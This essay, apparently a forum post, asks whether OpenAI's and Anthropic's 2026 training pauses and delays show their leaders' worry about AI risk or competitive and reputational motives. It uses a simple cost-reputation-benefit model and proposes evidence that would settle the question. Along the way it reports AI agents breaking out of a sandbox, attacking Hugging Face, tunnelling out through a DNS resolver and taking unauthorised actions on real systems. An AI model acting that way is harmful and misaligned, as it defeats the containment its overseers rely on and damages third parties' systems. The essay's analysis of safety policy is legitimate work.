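In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: the attack, and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

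The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline found that it could use a DNS resolver, a service that turns web addresses into the numeric addresses computers use, and sent queries through it to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted until 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models.

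Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, as the competition explanation predicts. By September OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. It had admitted to dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, and Altman addressed the UN Security Council in the week after the second escape. Almost any chief executive might have stopped training in those circumstances.

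Altman's beliefs seem to have changed because of the attack. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later said the pace of AI development might have to slow. The attack could therefore have caused both his new view and the pause, without either causing the other.

OpenAI's allocation of computing power supports this reading. In 2023, weeks after Altman signed the statement on extinction, the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team that reportedly never received it. In August 2026, OpenAI accepted new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). These are shares of different totals, so they can't be compared exactly. But Altman ran OpenAI both times,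 and the breach apparently did more to increase the computing power used for safety than the fears he had stated for years.

OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework as Astra approached the top threshold. If competition drives a lab's conduct, the new rules should make it easier to keep training such a model. A researcher could check this by comparing the old and new requirements line by line.

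Anthropic behaved much like OpenAI that summer. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems in three incidents because a contractor's test environment was misconfigured. Five days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed weak operational security and a model too willing to do harm to finish a task.

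According to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed. It then paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, and revealed this about two weeks after OpenAI announced its own pause. Amodei has warned about catastrophe more consistently than Altman, but Altman's lab was the first of the two to announce a pause.

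Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggested that the two companies were competing to look more attuned to safety without losing customers. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. This move supports the belief explanation better than the pause does, because it began before the summer's incidents and took engineers off product work. However, a sceptical leader might have done the same if Anthropic's newest models had become an attractive target for thieves.

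Internal messages from the first days after each incident could show whether Altman and Amodei ordered the pauses or merely approved what their security teams had already done, and whether anyone mentioned the share sale. Records of earlier, unpublicised escapes would be even more useful. If a lab had kept training after a similar one, publicity would be the most likely reason for the later pause.

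### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to an incident or to credible concern that one had occurred. Of everything in these cases, this delay best matches what the belief explanation predicts.

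The events of the summer may still have contributed to the delay. Anthropic had just spent months fixing weaknesses that the earlier incidents had exposed, and it could have raised its standards because of what it learned. Its competitive position had also improved. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would delay only when it was ahead, and by November it was one of the leaders. OpenAI had lost about three and a half weeks to its own pauses, so Anthropic lost less ground by waiting six weeks than it would have a year earlier.

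The lengths of these stoppages are not directly comparable, because OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models altogether, while Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its other research.

That difference explains why the delay may do little to postpone danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model behind the figure slightly underestimates the effect. While the training run is delayed, researchers can keep improving their methods and may later make up most of the lost time.

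Amodei sees six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim and the forecasters' can both be true, because he is describing how much ground the delay might make Anthropic lose to its rivals, while they are estimating how much later dangerous AI will arrive.

To learn about Amodei's beliefs from a delay, a researcher should consider what it cost Anthropic. Suppose a delay costs the company *C* and improves its reputation by *R*, and a worried leader also values the added safety at *B*. An unworried leader will delay if *R* is greater than *C*, while a worried one will delay if *R* + *B* is greater than *C*. The delay is therefore evidence of worry only if *C* is between *R* and *R* + *B*.

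For example, let *C* be 10 and *B* be 8. If the delay adds 4 in reputation, only the worried leader will go ahead, because that leader gains 8 + 4 = 12, while the unworried leader gains only 4. If the delay adds 12 in reputation, both will go ahead, and outsiders learn nothing about their beliefs. Outsiders can therefore infer little about a leader's beliefs from an act with a low *C*, or from one with a high *C* if the gain in reputation offsets it.

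The estimate of two to three days is better evidence that *C* was small than that *B* was, because a lab that can make up the lost time gives up less by waiting. Anthropic could also have used the idle chips to serve paying customers. *B* would be small for someone who only wanted to postpone dangerous AI, but Amodei's stated aim was a better-protected and better-aligned model, which he might value highly even if it arrived almost on time.

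Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had finished pretraining one set of models and now needed its computers for the later stages of training. Someone else replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay announced so publicly.

Anthropic announced other restrictions on the same day, and some may cost more. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, which means giving up sales. But it could still use those models for its own research, so the pause won't necessarily slow its progress.

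Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland's group predicts that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two results are not independent, but both suggest that the 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay, because Anthropic would repeat it with every new model. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company can drop it.

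Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. He is arguing that the measures are too small. Amodei may still be frightened of the risks, and may also be worried about competitors catching up.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. To judge what its leaders believe, a researcher would need to list the sacrifices Anthropic declined to make as well as the ones it made.

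Anthropic's prospectus may indicate how much the company expected the delay to cost. Lotz notes that Amodei published the essay announcing the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. American companies must tell people who buy their shares about anything likely to affect the price. If Anthropic had decided on the delay before the sale and left it out of the prospectus, its lawyers presumably thought it would cost little. That inference fails if the prospectus included a warning about the delay, or if the company decided on it only after the sale.

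A schedule for Anthropic's computers drawn up in October would be even more informative, because it would show whether the company had planned to start training in November. METR's staff could check it without publishing it.

January 2027 should provide another test. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reported that Amodei said Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic could list now the progress that would satisfy it and give the list to METR. If a rival then released a stronger model and Anthropic kept waiting because it had not met its own standard, competition would be a poor explanation for its conduct. Fear would be a poor explanation if Anthropic started training before meeting that standard.
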